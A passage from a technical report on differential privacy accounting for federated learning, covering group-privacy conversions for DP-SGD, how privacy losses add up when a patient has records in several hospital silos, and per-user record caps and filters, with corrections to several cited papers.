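D_α(P‖Q) ≤ kα/(kα − 1) · D_((kα−1)/(k−1))(P‖R) + D_(kα)(R‖Q).

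Let P and R differ in k − 1 records and R and Q in one. Assume the rule already holds for k − 1 records. The first divergence is then at most (k − 1)² · r · (kα − 1)/(k − 1), and multiplying this bound by the fraction in front gives k(k − 1)rα. The second divergence is at most rkα. The two bounds add up to exactly k²rα.

Strictly, DP-SGD does not meet the condition for the k² rule with a useful r, because sampling stops helping at very high orders and the loss of the test run approaches 2,000α. But the argument for k records at order α uses the single-record loss only at orders up to kα. For 32 records the best final order is about 1.25, so only orders up to 40 matter, and at those orders the loss of the test run is at most 0.207α. The k² rule is therefore valid with r = 0.207 and gives ε ≈ 309.

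Gaussian differential privacy gives nearly the same answer by a different route. Let g(a) be the highest rate at which any test can detect a record if its false-alarm rate is a. A test that raises the alarm on D₀ with probability a raises it on D₁ with probability at most g(a), on D₂ with probability at most g(g(a)), and so on for k links. For a mechanism with parameter μ,

g(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ),

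so each link adds μ inside the bracket, and k records cost exactly kμ. The test run has μ ≈ 0.64. The table sets this estimate beside upper bounds from the two Rényi rules, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Records k | ε estimated from kμ | ε from the k² rule | ε from Mironov's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 34 | 36 | 99 |
| 16 | 95 | 100 | 546 |
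| 32 | 295 | 309 | 3,270 |
| 64 | 1,010 | 1,060 | 20,100 |

Kato and colleagues report ε values that are about 7 times too high for 32 records and 11 times too high for 64. They use these values to argue that group privacy deteriorates too quickly to be practical. Correcting the values hardly weakens this argument, because an ε of 300 gives a patient no more useful protection than an ε of 2,100.

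The guarantee is lost long before 32 records. An attacker who starts from even odds and knows everything else can guess correctly at most 63% of the time whether one record was in the data. The limit rises to 74% for two records, 90% for four, and 99.5% for eight.

ε grows linearly with k at first and quadratically later. For a Gaussian mechanism, ε is approximately (kμ)²/2 + 4kμ at this δ. The linear term is larger while kμ is below about 8, or up to 12 records in this run. If the starting guarantee is weaker (a larger μ), the quadratic term becomes the larger one at a smaller k.

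To restore ε = 2.85 for a group of 32 records, the hospital has to divide μ by 32. It could raise σ from 5 to about 158, or keep σ and train for about 100 steps instead of 100,000. It could instead cut the sampling rate by a factor of 32, to about three records per batch if it has 10,000 records. All three options are unattractive, which is why the cap on records per user matters so much later in this report.

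The chain of tests works for any mechanism, not only Gaussian ones. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, state the general formula but warn that it is usually loose, because it assumes the worst case at every link. The pair of databases that gives the worst case may change with the false-alarm rate, and in that case no actual chain of databases attains the bound. They recommend directly analyzing how k records affect the output, which for a plain Gaussian mechanism again gives kμ.

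### Counting the sampled records

For DP-SGD, a direct analysis of group privacy considers how many of the group's records enter each batch. If a patient has eight admissions and each is sampled with probability q = 0.01, a batch usually contains none of them, sometimes one and very rarely more. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, uses this to calculate the group's guarantee exactly.

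Suppose one training step starts from a fixed model and uses either D or D′, where D′ is D plus a group of k records. Poisson sampling picks each record independently, so the part of the batch that comes from D has the same distribution in both cases. We can assume the attacker knows that part, since averaging over it can only make the two cases harder to tell apart. The attacker can then subtract that part's gradients and divide by the clipping bound R. Under D, this leaves only noise with standard deviation σ. If the batch contains K members of the group under D′, their clipped gradients shift the noise by at most K.

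K has the Binomial(k, q) distribution. The shift is longest when all the group's gradients point the same way, and a lemma from earlier work lets one replace the high-dimensional vectors by that one-dimensional worst case. The attacker therefore has to tell N(0, σ²) from the mixture

Σⱼ C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j) · N(j, σ²).

This holds whatever model the step starts from, so it holds for all T steps in sequence. The accountant computes the distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities) for one step, convolves T copies of it, and reads off ε at the target δ. It does this for both adding and removing the group, and reports the larger ε. The calculation never requires an ε for one record at a tiny δ.

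The result can't be improved without further assumptions, because Ganesh gives a training problem that attains it. The model has one parameter, the k records always have gradient −1, and all others have gradient 0. The proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. In a federation, outsiders see only the final model, which could in principle reveal less. Ganesh conjectures that for general non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the difference is marginal and may be zero.

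Ganesh compares the exact method with the textbook (ε, δ) conversion on a common benchmark, 20 passes over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with T = 2,000, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The textbook conversion gives an ε that grows exponentially with k. The exact ε stays close to k times the value for one record, even where it reaches about 50. With σ = 1, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned ε = ∞ for any group of nine or more, because the δ required for one record was too small to compute with. The exact method works for such groups and is now part of Google's open-source dp-accounting library.

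The near-linear growth in this benchmark is consistent with the quadratic growth in the table. An ε of about 50 is still in the range where the linear term is larger. Kato and colleagues' run has 50 times as many steps, and its larger groups are far beyond that range.

Does counting the sampled records lower the figures in the table? Bu and colleagues' estimate of μ extends easily to groups. Replace the chi-squared divergence of one record's step by that of the mixture, which gives

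μ_k = √(T · (E[e^(KK′/σ²)] − 1)),

where K and K′ are independent draws from Binomial(k, q). For 32 records in the test run μ_k is 20.6, compared with 20.4 for 32μ, and ε is about 299. So the exact analysis gives no further discount here. The μ for one record already includes the benefit of sampling, and over 100,000 steps the group's total loss is close to Gaussian anyway. The method improves on the lossy conversions, but the underlying cost of protecting 32 records remains.

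The shortcut fails when there is little noise. With σ = 1, q = 0.01 and nine records, the event that all nine land in the same batch dominates the expectation, and therefore the estimate, even though it happens only about once in 10¹⁸ steps and will never occur in a training run. Such cases need the full convolution.

### Between the two

A closed formula would be more convenient than a convolution, and Jiang and colleagues offer one. They observe that a batch contains only kq of the group's records on average, while the standard conversion treats the sampled mechanism as a black box and scales its loss as if all k mattered. Their bound on the Rényi loss of one step is

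1/(α − 1) · log Σⱼ C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j) · e^((α−1)αj²/(2σ²)).

In the paper's experiments, this approach needs less than a tenth of the noise that Mironov's rule requires in several settings, and image classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are consistently more accurate at the same guarantee. The paper also proves that the approach saves a factor of about k^0.58 when kq exceeds 1 and σ grows in proportion to k.

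Cross-silo training is often outside that range, since with q = 0.01, kq exceeds 1 only for groups of more than 100 records. The proof compares each possible number of sampled records with zero separately, then averages the results. This doesn't account for the fact that a small chance of a shift is much harder to detect than a certain shift. For a single record in the test run, the bound is about 100 times the standard one. For 32 records, it gives ε ≈ 1,035, which is a third of the value from Mironov's rule but more than three times the value from the k² rule.

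Jiang and colleagues call their bound asymptotically tight because it matches a lower bound up to an additive constant. But that constant applies to a single step, so over a run of 100,000 steps the gap can grow to 100,000 times the constant.

### Replacing records, and fixed batches

All of this assumes that the k records are either all present or all absent. More generally, some records in a group may be added while others are removed. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) proves the tight result for this case. If D′ lacks some records of D and has others instead, the attacker has to tell two mixtures apart. The removed records that are sampled shift the noise to the right in one mixture, and the added records that are sampled shift it to the left in the other. The number of records sampled is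 binomial in each.

The mixed case matters if a federation defines neighbours by replacement, which doubles the possible shift. The estimate for k records then becomes 2kμ. In the test run, replacing four records leads to the same privacy loss as removing eight.

In an example from Schuchardt and colleagues with σ = 5, q = 0.001 and a privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for groups of 16, the generic conversion allows fewer than 100 steps of DP-SGD, while the joint analysis allows more than 1,000. They found that the generic conversion becomes more accurate for a single step as the noise increases and the sampling rate falls, but its small overestimate of the privacy loss adds up over many steps.

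Many training programs draw batches of fixed size B instead of sampling each record independently. A group member who enters the batch then takes another record's place, so one sampled record can move the sum by 2R. The number of group members in the batch follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Ganesh shows that the same method works with twice that number as the shift. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, fixed batches of 500 needed double the noise to give nearly the same ε as Poisson sampling. A hospital that trains with fixed batches but calculates ε for Poisson sampling will therefore report too small an ε.

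### One run, many values of k

Guarantees for several values of k can be reported for a single training run. Ganev and colleagues point out that for Gaussian mechanisms, one can set the noise for a chosen group size and then calculate the guarantee for any other. In the test run, ε is 2.85 for a patient with one admission, about 6 for two admissions and about 36 for eight. Each value holds only for patients with at most that many records in the training data.

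## What changes when one user has records in several silos?

Suppose five hospitals each hold a record of one admission for the same patient. Removing her from the federation changes all five databases, so every hospital's output contains evidence about her. Her privacy losses at the five hospitals add up, so the largest one does not bound the total.

The maximum rule fails even for a simple release. Suppose each hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain diagnosis, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added. If the patient has the diagnosis, she adds one to every count. Each count alone has μ = 1, or ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the five counts together had the same guarantee, an attacker who knows all the other patients and starts from even odds could guess whether her records are included with at most 69% accuracy.

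The attacker can do much better by subtracting the other patients from each count and adding the results. The total averages 0 without her and 5 with her. Its noise has a standard deviation of only √5 ≈ 2.24, because independent errors partly cancel. Guessing "present" when the total exceeds 2.5 and "absent" otherwise is right 87% of the time. The five counts together have μ = √5, which gives ε = 11.5.

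In Rényi terms, the cost rises from α/(2σ²) for one silo to exactly 5α/(2σ²) for five. In the proof of the maximum rule, only one silo's term of the divergence can be above zero. For this patient all five can be:

D_α(joint‖joint′) = Σ_s D_α(P_s‖P′_s) ≤ Σ_s ρ_s.

The last sum runs over the silos that hold the user's records, and ρ_s covers all of her records in silo s. The transcript argument extends this to many rounds on a shared model. Once the history is fixed, the terms for silos without her records cancel as before, and each round adds at most the sum of the losses from the silos that hold them.

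*Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) proves that the silos' ε's can add up in full, using Laplace noise, which has a two-sided exponential distribution. For example, suppose five hospitals each use ε = 1, and a patient's record raises the value at each hospital from 0 to 1 before noise is added. All five outputs exceed 1 with probability 3.1% if she is in the data and 0.02% if she is not. The ratio is e⁵ ≈ 148, whereas the maximum rule, which counts only the largest ε, would allow at most e ≈ 2.7.

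The mistake is easy to make because hospitals can satisfy the rule's condition even when they share patients. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025), for example, states the rule for datasets that do not overlap, meaning that they have no records in common.

*Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (Smith, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for the total privacy loss when an analyst runs many queries on one table. The total can range from the largest single loss to the sum of all the losses. If the queries read disjoint parts of the table, the total is the largest single loss, but the losses of queries that can read the same row add up. The total therefore depends on the set of queries covering one row whose losses have the largest sum, which the paper calls the maximum overlap.

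The same result applies to a federation, with patients in place of rows and silos in place of queries. The federation's μ is the largest value of √(Σ_s μ_s²) for any patient, where the sum runs over the silos that hold her records. In the analyst's case the queries fix the overlap, but a federation has to enforce a limit on it, even if no current patient has records in more than three silos, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible database.

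### A claim and its reversal

In a 2021 workshop paper, Marathe and colleagues wrongly concluded that if each silo protects a person's records locally, the person has the same protection across all silos. Their example was a customer whose purchases are spread over several online shops. They reasoned that the noise in each batch completely hides her contribution to that batch, so the aggregate reveals nothing about her. For a variant in which the server adds the noise, they called the same conclusion trivially provable, arguing that Gaussian noise adds up.

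Gaussian noise from separate silos adds up more slowly than the contributions it is meant to hide. If a patient's gradients at five hospitals point the same way, their sum is five times as long as one of them, while the noise grows only by a factor of √5. The noise also doesn't hide any contribution completely. It limits how much evidence one release provides about the patient, so five releases provide more evidence than one.

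Secure aggregation does not help in this case either. It lowered μ for a single record only because the other hospitals added noise but no information about that record. When every hospital adds the same amount of noise and the same amount of information about the user, the sum reveals as much about the user as the separate updates do.

Marathe and colleagues reversed the claim in their 2022 preprint and named the effect horizontal composition. Under their theorem, a person's privacy losses compose adaptively when the silos' updates are averaged, so the composition rules for successive training steps also apply across silos.

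The proof uses an example in which two silos hold records of one person, and each silo's records affect different parameters of the model. Averaging adds and rescales two updates that do not overlap, and the preprint infers that it reduces neither privacy loss. The theorem is correct, but the example does not prove it for an observer who sees only the average, because each silo adds noise to every parameter, including those that only the other silo's records affect. The two updates together shift the sum by √2·R, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation √2·σR, so μ is 1/σ, the same as for one silo.

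Updates that point in the same direction weaken the guarantee more, because they shift the sum by 2R, which gives μ = √2/σ. In the preprint, the server receives each silo's update separately, so μ is √2/σ whether or not the updates point in the same direction. The upper bound follows from ordinary composition, with the averaging treated as post-processing.

Kato and colleagues use the aligned case for their simplest method, in which each silo clips its whole update to length C. A user with records in all |S| silos can change the sum of the updates by up to |S|·C. To give the sum enough noise, each silo has to add √|S| times as much as it would if the user had records only there.

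### How many rounds are left?

The preprint also calculates how much training must be shortened to offset horizontal composition. Suppose each silo gives a person an (ε, δ) guarantee over R rounds, and s silos take part in each round. According to the theorem, the federation as a whole gives the same (ε, δ) guarantee if it trains for only R/√s rounds.

That is not enough. With T steps per round, the preprint's own proof has the loss growing in proportion to √(TRs). Replacing R by R/√s gives

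√(T · (R/√s) · s) = s^(1/4) · √(TR),

which is still too large by a factor of s^(1/4). Only R/s rounds bring the loss back to √(TR).

The error comes from mixing square-root growth with linear growth. In the proof, s silos multiply the loss by √s. The proof then divides the number of rounds by √s, as if the loss were proportional to the number of rounds. At one point it does assign each round 1/R of the total loss, but elsewhere the preprint uses 1/√R, which fits square-root growth.

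Marathe and colleagues simulated 16 silos and spread every person's records evenly over all of them. To meet a target of ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, they cut training from 100 rounds to 25 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and from 200 to 50 on lines from Shakespeare's plays. The square-root rule allows only about 6 rounds on FEMNIST and 12 on Shakespeare, so the privacy loss, measured by μ, was 16^(1/4) = 2 times the target. If the target is read as a Gaussian guarantee, μ was about 1.85 instead of 0.93, and ε was about 9 instead of 4.

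They also tried keeping all the rounds and calculating the noise as if there were s times as many steps. This method is correct but requires roughly √s times the noise, or four times as much for 16 silos. They dropped it because the models were consistently less accurate than those from shorter training, but the comparison was unfair because only the larger noise provided the full guarantee.

A federation could also divide the sampling rate by √s. In all three cases, s only needs to be the largest number of silos that may hold the same person's records. If the 16 silos ensure that nobody is in more than three of them, they can train for a third of the rounds instead of a sixteenth.

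### Adding ε and δ

Liu and Li define cross-silo person-level differential privacy, which is essentially the user-level definition of Kato and colleagues. If each silo i gives a person an (εᵢ, δᵢ) guarantee, the joint output satisfies (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differential privacy for that person. Liu and Li present this bound as standard composition under a new definition of neighbouring databases, and start from it to study when an attacker can identify someone.

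The proof for δ = 0 changes one silo's data at a time, much as the proof of group privacy removes one record at a time. Silos without a user's records add no step, so the bound on her privacy loss again depends only on the silos that hold her data.

For the bound, Liu and Li assume that each person has at most one record per silo and that the silos do not communicate while their mechanisms run. Federated training breaks the second assumption after the first round, but the transcript argument makes it unnecessary. Liu and Li relax the first assumption by applying the (ε, δ) group-privacy rule within any silo where a person has several records, before adding across silos.

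The proof for δ > 0 has a gap. It relies on the claim that the outputs more than e^ε times as likely with the person's records as without them have a total probability of at most δ when her records are included. Differential privacy guarantees only that this probability is at most δ more than e^ε times the probability of the same outputs without her records. For one Gaussian release with μ = 1 and ε = 4.38, these outputs have probability 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ with her records, about five times δ.

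The bound still holds. To prove it, we can again change the user's records one silo at a time, averaging over the other silos' outputs, and cap each intermediate probability at 1. The cap prevents the next silo's factor e^ε from multiplying a δ already added.

Adding the silos' ε values gives a valid but loose bound. For the five noisy counts, the sum is ε = 21.9 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the true value is 11.5 at the stricter δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding the Rényi privacy bounds at each order α and converting the total to ε once gives 12.3. Silos that want a useful combined figure therefore need to share their Rényi curves or their values of μ, not just ε and δ.

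A silo cannot measure the combined loss by studying its own output. In an example constructed by Liu and Li, one silo holds a random bit and the other holds a bit that records whether the first bit differs from a secret one. Each silo publishes its bit after randomly flipping it with a probability that depends on ε (27% for ε = 1). Neither output alone carries any information about the secret bit, but at that setting, comparing the two gives its correct value 61% of the time.

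### Two valid routes

Patients often have several records at one hospital and a few at others. A federation then has to convert privacy losses for single records into losses for groups of records, and combine the losses across silos. It can do these two steps in either order.

Route A first combines the silos' guarantees by taking the largest record-level loss of any silo, then converts that loss for k records, where k is the patient's total over all silos. Kato and colleagues use this order in their theorem on ULDP-GROUP-k. Taking the maximum is valid because the group argument removes one record at a time, and each removal changes a single silo.

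Route B does the conversion first, with each silo s calculating the loss for the k_s records it may use per patient. The federation then adds these losses across the silos.

Converting first and then taking the maximum repeats the five-hospital mistake. The table compares the results for eight records in equal silos, each running an unsampled Gaussian mechanism with a privacy loss of ρ per record. A group of k records in one silo has a privacy loss of k²ρ.

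| Where the eight records are | Route A | Route B | Convert, then take the maximum (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one silo | 64ρ | 64ρ | 64ρ |
| Four in each of two silos | 64ρ | 32ρ | 16ρ |
| Two in each of four silos | 64ρ | 16ρ | 4ρ |
| One in each of eight silos | 64ρ | 8ρ | ρ |

If observers see every silo's update, Route B gives the exact worst case in each row. Its value never exceeds Route A's, because the sum of the squares of the k_s is at most the square of their sum. The ratio of Route A's value to Route B's is largest when the user's records are spread evenly, and it then equals the number of silos that hold them.

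Looser conversions widen the gap between Route A and Route B. Under Mironov's rule, which Kato and colleagues use, Route A gives a bound of 216ρ for the eight records at the same final order α. Route B gives 72ρ for two silos, 24ρ for four and 8ρ for eight, because it applies the rule only to small groups.

Route B has an advantage over Route A only if the federation sets a quota for each silo, which limits how many records the silo may use per patient. If the federation caps only a patient's total at k, its guarantee must cover a patient who has all k records in the weakest silo. This distribution gives the largest privacy loss under Route B, and that loss is the same as under Route A.

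Secure aggregation can remove the difference between the rows. Suppose eight equal silos combine their updates after every step, nobody colludes and observers see only the sum. The patient's eight records can shift the sum by at most 8R, however they are spread across the silos, and the sum includes the noise from all eight silos. The privacy loss bound is then 8ρ in every row. As with single records, this gain disappears if the other silos collude.

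### The three hospitals at user level

The three hospitals with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 admissions have record-level μ's of about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.16. For DP-SGD, k records at one hospital have a loss of roughly kμ, so under Route B a patient's total is

μ ≈ √((0.64·k₁)² + (0.32·k₂)² + (0.16·k₃)²).

The table applies this estimate to several limits on a patient's records, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Records allowed per patient | Most records in total | μ | ε |
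|---|---|---|---|
| One in the whole federation | 1 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| One at each hospital | 3 | 0.73 | 3.1 |
| Four in total, at any hospital | 4 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Quotas of 2, 1 and 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 6.1 |
| Quotas of 1, 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| Quotas of 1, 2 and 4 | 7 | 1.11 | 4.9 |

A global cap of four records allows a large privacy loss because all four may be at the smallest hospital, where μ is then 4 × 0.64. Quotas of 2, 1 and 1 also allow four records, but reduce ε from about 14 to about 6. An attacker who starts from even odds can be right 90% of the time under the cap and 75% under the quotas. These figures are central-limit estimates. Upper bounds on ε from Rényi accounting and the k² rule are slightly higher, at about 15 for the cap and 6.6 for the quotas.

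Larger hospitals should have larger quotas. Four records at the largest hospital add as much privacy loss as one at the smallest, because the largest samples each record a quarter as often. Quotas of 1, 2 and 4, from the smallest hospital to the largest, therefore let a patient contribute up to seven records at a lower ε than quotas of 2, 1 and 1, which allow only four.

The routes give very different guarantees for the patient with one record at hospital A, four at B and two at C. If A is the smallest hospital and C the largest, Route A counts all seven of her records as if they were at A, and gives ε ≈ 28. Route B, with quotas of 1, 4 and 2 that also admit all her records, gives ε ≈ 6.9.

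With one record at each hospital, the invalid maximum would give 2.6 instead of 3.1. The error is small only because the smallest hospital dominates the total. With five equal silos, the maximum gave 4.4 instead of 11.5. A federation that tests its accounting on silos of very different sizes could therefore easily miss the error.

Quotas also have a practical advantage, since a hospital can enforce its own using only its own records, whereas a cap on the total requires matching people across silos. The local algorithms of Marathe and colleagues don't require this matching either, though each silo must be able to identify which of its own records belong to the same person.

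Quotas alone give a weak guarantee when there are many silos. In a federation of fifty hospitals like the smallest one here, each with a quota of one, the guarantee has to allow for a patient who has been to all fifty. That gives μ ≈ 4.5 and ε ≈ 29. Judging by the PCORnet data, hardly anyone has been to that many. If the hospitals also agreed that no more than three of them would use any one patient's records, ε would fall to about 4.9, but to enforce that limit they would have to find out which patients they share.

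## How do the cap and the filter complete the user-level guarantee?

With the group rule, a hospital can calculate the privacy guarantee for any four records, but some of its patients have five. A guarantee for any k records protects every person's full set of records only if nobody contributes more than k records to training. Kato and colleagues therefore filter the records before training. Apart from this filter, their method, ULDP-GROUP-k, is ordinary federated learning with DP-SGD in every silo.

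### The algorithm

Every record has a flag, which is 1 if training may use the record and 0 if not. Write b(s, u, i) for the flag of user u's i-th record in silo s. For every user u, the flags must satisfy

Σ_s Σ_i b(s, u, i) ≤ k,

where the sum runs over all silos. The federation sets the flags before the first round and keeps them for the whole run. In every round, each silo drops its records with flag 0, runs DP-SGD on the rest for Q passes and sends its update to the server.

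The patient with one record at hospital A, four at B and two at C has seven records in total, so a cap of four removes at least three of them. The flags may keep all four at B, or one at A, two at B and one at C. After the filter has run, DP-SGD does not require information about which records belong to the same person.

Kato and colleagues' proof requires the same flags in every round because it first adds up a record's privacy loss over the whole run and then converts the total into a guarantee for k records. If a hospital used a different four of a patient's forty admissions in each round, all forty would take part in the run, and the conversion would have to cover forty records instead of four.

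One can avoid this by converting within each round, when at most four of her records are in use, and then adding up the rounds. If every silo keeps its noise and sampling rate constant, the bound is the same as with fixed flags. A federation could therefore rotate a patient's records and learn from all forty, as long as it chooses them for each patient separately.

### The theorem, step by step

The table follows the proof, with k = 2^c.

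| Step | Guarantee after the step | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each silo runs DP-SGD on its filtered records | (α, ρ_s) for one record in silo s | Clipping of each record's gradient; noise and sampling rates fixed in advance |
| Take the largest loss of any silo | (α, ρ) for one record anywhere, where ρ = max_s ρ_s | No record in two silos; independent noise; neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record |
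| Convert to groups | (α/k, 3^c·ρ) for any k records | α of at least 2k |
| Convert to ε and δ | (ε, δ) for any k records | A chosen δ |
| Bring in the filter | (ε, δ) for one user | At most k retained records per user over all silos; no effect of one user's records on the selection of another's |

Writing β for α/k, the order that remains after the group conversion, the result is

ε = 3^c·ρ + log((β − 1)/β) − (log δ + log β)/(β − 1).

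The printed theorem has k where it should have c, the same slip as in the group rule, and Kato and colleagues did not correct it in the version published in 2024.

Of the three hospitals with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 admissions, the smallest has the largest loss at order 8, ρ = 1.64. With a cap of four, or 2², Mironov's group conversion rule multiplies this loss by 3² = 9 and lowers the order to 2. The loss becomes 14.8, and converting it to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ adds 10.1, which gives an ε of about 25. The other steps do not depend on how the group conversion works, so the federation can replace Mironov's rule with the tighter k² rule and get an ε of about 15.

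Mironov's rule covers only powers of two, so a cap of six requires the bound for eight. In their experiments, Kato and colleagues report ε for the largest power of two below the cap, which here would be four. They deliberately underestimate ε to show that even the underestimate is large, so their figures are not guarantees.

The filter also affects the first step, because a silo has to calculate ρ_s for the data it actually trains on. Suppose the smallest hospital lowers its cap from four to two, and the filter leaves 8,000 of its 10,000 admissions. With the same batch size, it now samples each record at a rate of 0.0125 instead of 0.01, which raises the estimated μ for one record from 0.64 to 0.80. For a patient with two records, ε is about 7.6, compared with 5.8 if the hospital had kept all its admissions. This is still much lower than the ε of about 14 with a cap of four.

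### Why there has to be a cap

The hospitals need the filter even if no current patient has more than four admissions, because the guarantee also has to cover a database with an additional patient who has fifty. At the smallest hospital, her μ would be about 50 × 0.64 = 32, which is large enough for an attacker to be practically certain that she is in the data. Raising k to fifty or any other finite number would not solve the problem, because without a cap another possible patient could always have more than k admissions.

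Kato and colleagues show that a mechanism that protects any group of k records also protects every user, provided no user has more than k records in the database. On its own, this guarantee holds only if the data meet that limit. The filter removes the condition because its output meets the limit whatever data the hospitals put in.

For the proof to hold, the filter must meet the limit and also turn two databases that differ in one user into two that differ in at most k records. It does the latter if it chooses which of each user's records to keep based only on that user's records.

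Let D(u) be the records of user u, and let f be the rule that picks at most k of them. The filtered database F(D) is the union of f(D(u)) over all users. Let D′ be D with one user, v, removed. The other users' records are unchanged, so f keeps the same ones, and F(D′) is F(D) without the records in f(D(v)), of which there are at most k. The training mechanism M protects any k records, so M(F(D)) and M(F(D′)) satisfy the differential privacy inequality, however many records v had before the filter.

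The rule may also be random, as long as each user's draw is independent of everyone else's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* makes the same point informally, noting that users can each pick b of their own examples without interfering with anyone else's selection.

The argument compares a database that contains the user with one that doesn't. The definition of user-level privacy, "differs in at most one user's records", can also cover a user who is in both databases but with different records. The filter may then keep k of her records in one database and k different ones in the other, which makes 2k changes. With the cap of four, this would raise the estimate for the smallest hospital from 14 to 34. A federation should state which comparison its ε is for.

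### Truncation or exclusion

If a patient has more than k records, a filter can keep k of them (truncation) or drop them all (exclusion). The flags allow both, since an excluded patient's flags are all zero.

Exclusion is easier than truncation but discards much more data. One dataset in *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) records the online activity of about 26,000 students, with a median of 270 records per student and a maximum of 6,389. With a cap of 270, exclusion would drop nearly half of the students and at least about two-thirds of the 11 million records. Truncation would keep 270 records from each student over the cap. In a hospital, exclusion would remove the patients who are admitted most often, whose records are the most useful for predicting readmission.

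The two are equally good for user-level privacy, since adding or removing a whole user changes at most k retained records under either. They differ when a single record is added or removed. In the table, truncation means keeping a user's first k records in a fixed order, such as by date.

| Change in the original data | Retained records that change under truncation | Under exclusion |
|---|---|---|
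| Add or remove a whole user | at most k | at most k |
| Add a record for a user who has fewer than k | 1 | 1 |
| Add a record for a user who has exactly k | 0 or 2 | k |
| Add a record for a user who has more than k | 0 or 2 | 0 |

Under exclusion, adding a (k+1)th record removes the other k. Under truncation, a new record replaces the kth if it comes earlier in the order, and otherwise changes nothing.

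If a hospital also wants to state an ε for single records, the ε from DP-SGD applies to the records that pass the filter, not to those in the hospital's files. For the smallest hospital with a cap of eight, ε is about 2.6 for a record that passes the filter. For a record in the files, truncation can lead to a swap of two records, which raises the estimate to 5.8. Exclusion raises it to 34, the same as for removing the whole patient.

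This record-level bound depends on the fixed order. Suppose a hospital instead keeps the k admissions that are most typical of each patient. One new admission can shift what is typical and replace the entire selection, which changes up to 2k retained records. The user-level guarantee for adding or removing a patient still holds, because the rule selects each patient's admissions using only that patient's records.

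### Hybrid-PDP: records with different budgets

Ding and colleagues prove the limit of two for a more general filter, called prefix truncation. Each record and each user has its own privacy budget ε, as might happen when several banks with different policies contribute data. The filter puts a user's records in order and keeps the longest run from the start whose budgets add up to no more than the user's budget. A cap of k is the special case in which all records have the same budget and the user's budget is k times as large.

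When records have unequal budgets, a poor choice of order can let one new record displace many others. In an example from the paper, a user has a budget of 1 and 100 records with budgets of 0.01 each, which all fit. If a new record with a budget of 1 comes first in the order, it uses up the user's whole budget and excludes the other 100.

Sorting the records from the smallest budget to the largest prevents this. If a retained record is removed, the next record may now fit within the user's budget. A second cannot also fit, because it needs at least as much budget as the removed record, and the old selection plus the next record already exceeded the user's budget. The selection therefore changes by at most two records.

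Ding and colleagues go on to show that this limit is not enough when budgets differ. A new record with a budget of 0.01 can displace one with a budget of 1. The later mechanism's bound for the two records together is 1.01, about a hundred times the new record's budget.

The full method avoids this problem by choosing a single threshold τ. It drops every record with a budget below τ and treats the rest as if their budget were exactly τ. It then caps each user's records at the user's budget divided by τ, rounded down. With τ = 0.2, a user with a budget of 1 keeps at most five records, and a user with a budget of 0.4 keeps at most two. The mechanism that runs on the filtered data gets only half of the remaining budget, because a possible swap counts as two changes. If the mechanism also protects against the replacement of a record, a swap counts as one change and the halving is unnecessary.

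A federation could use personal caps in the same way for patients who want stronger protection. The evidence for the method so far comes from counts, sums and maxima, not from model training.

### Rules that use other patients' records

Many reasonable filters violate the condition that one user's records must not affect which of another user's records are selected. Suppose a hospital can train on only six records, so it goes through its patients in alphabetical order and takes at most two records from each. If Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora have two records each, the hospital selects Ada's, Ben's and Cem's, but removing Ada's records would cause Dora's to be selected.

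| Database | Records that the filter keeps |
|---|---|
| With Ada | Ada 2, Ben 2, Cem 2 |
| Without Ada | Ben 2, Cem 2, Dora 2 |

Removing Ada also brings in Dora, so four retained records change even though the cap is two. A trace of Dora's rare diagnosis in the model is then evidence that Ada was absent. At the smallest hospital in the federation, with its usual training settings, this would raise the estimate from 5.8 to 14.

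Here the damage is at most 2k, because Ada's departure frees only two places. Other quotas do far more damage. If a hospital divides 40,000 places equally among 10,000 patients, each may contribute four records. Adding one more patient lowers everyone's share, rounded down, to three. If the original patients had all been using their full share, training loses 10,000 of their records. The group size in the theorem would then have to be about equal to the number of patients.

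Removing duplicates carries the same risk. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) studied a pipeline that discards near-identical images before training with DP-SGD. In this pipeline, a single image can determine whether many others are kept. When the accounting for DP-SGD gave an ε of 1, the true privacy loss of the whole pipeline was at least 7.5, and when it gave 3, at least 22. The accounting was correct for the filtered data, but the guarantee needed to cover everyone in the data before filtering.

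A federation that keeps such a rule has to account for the extra privacy loss. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate this loss for data prepared without added noise. They measure how many of the remaining records come out differently when one record changes, and by how much. Their bound improves most on group privacy for steps such as rescaling, which change many records slightly. They count keeping or dropping a record as the full distance of 1, so if changing one record alters a filter's decisions on m others, the privacy loss is roughly that of group privacy for m records. For a rule that treats every user separately, m is zero.

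### Records about two people

Sometimes a record belongs to more than one user, such as a payment between two customers or a birth record in both the mother's and the child's files. Selecting records for each user separately is then impossible, because keeping a payment counts toward both customers' caps.

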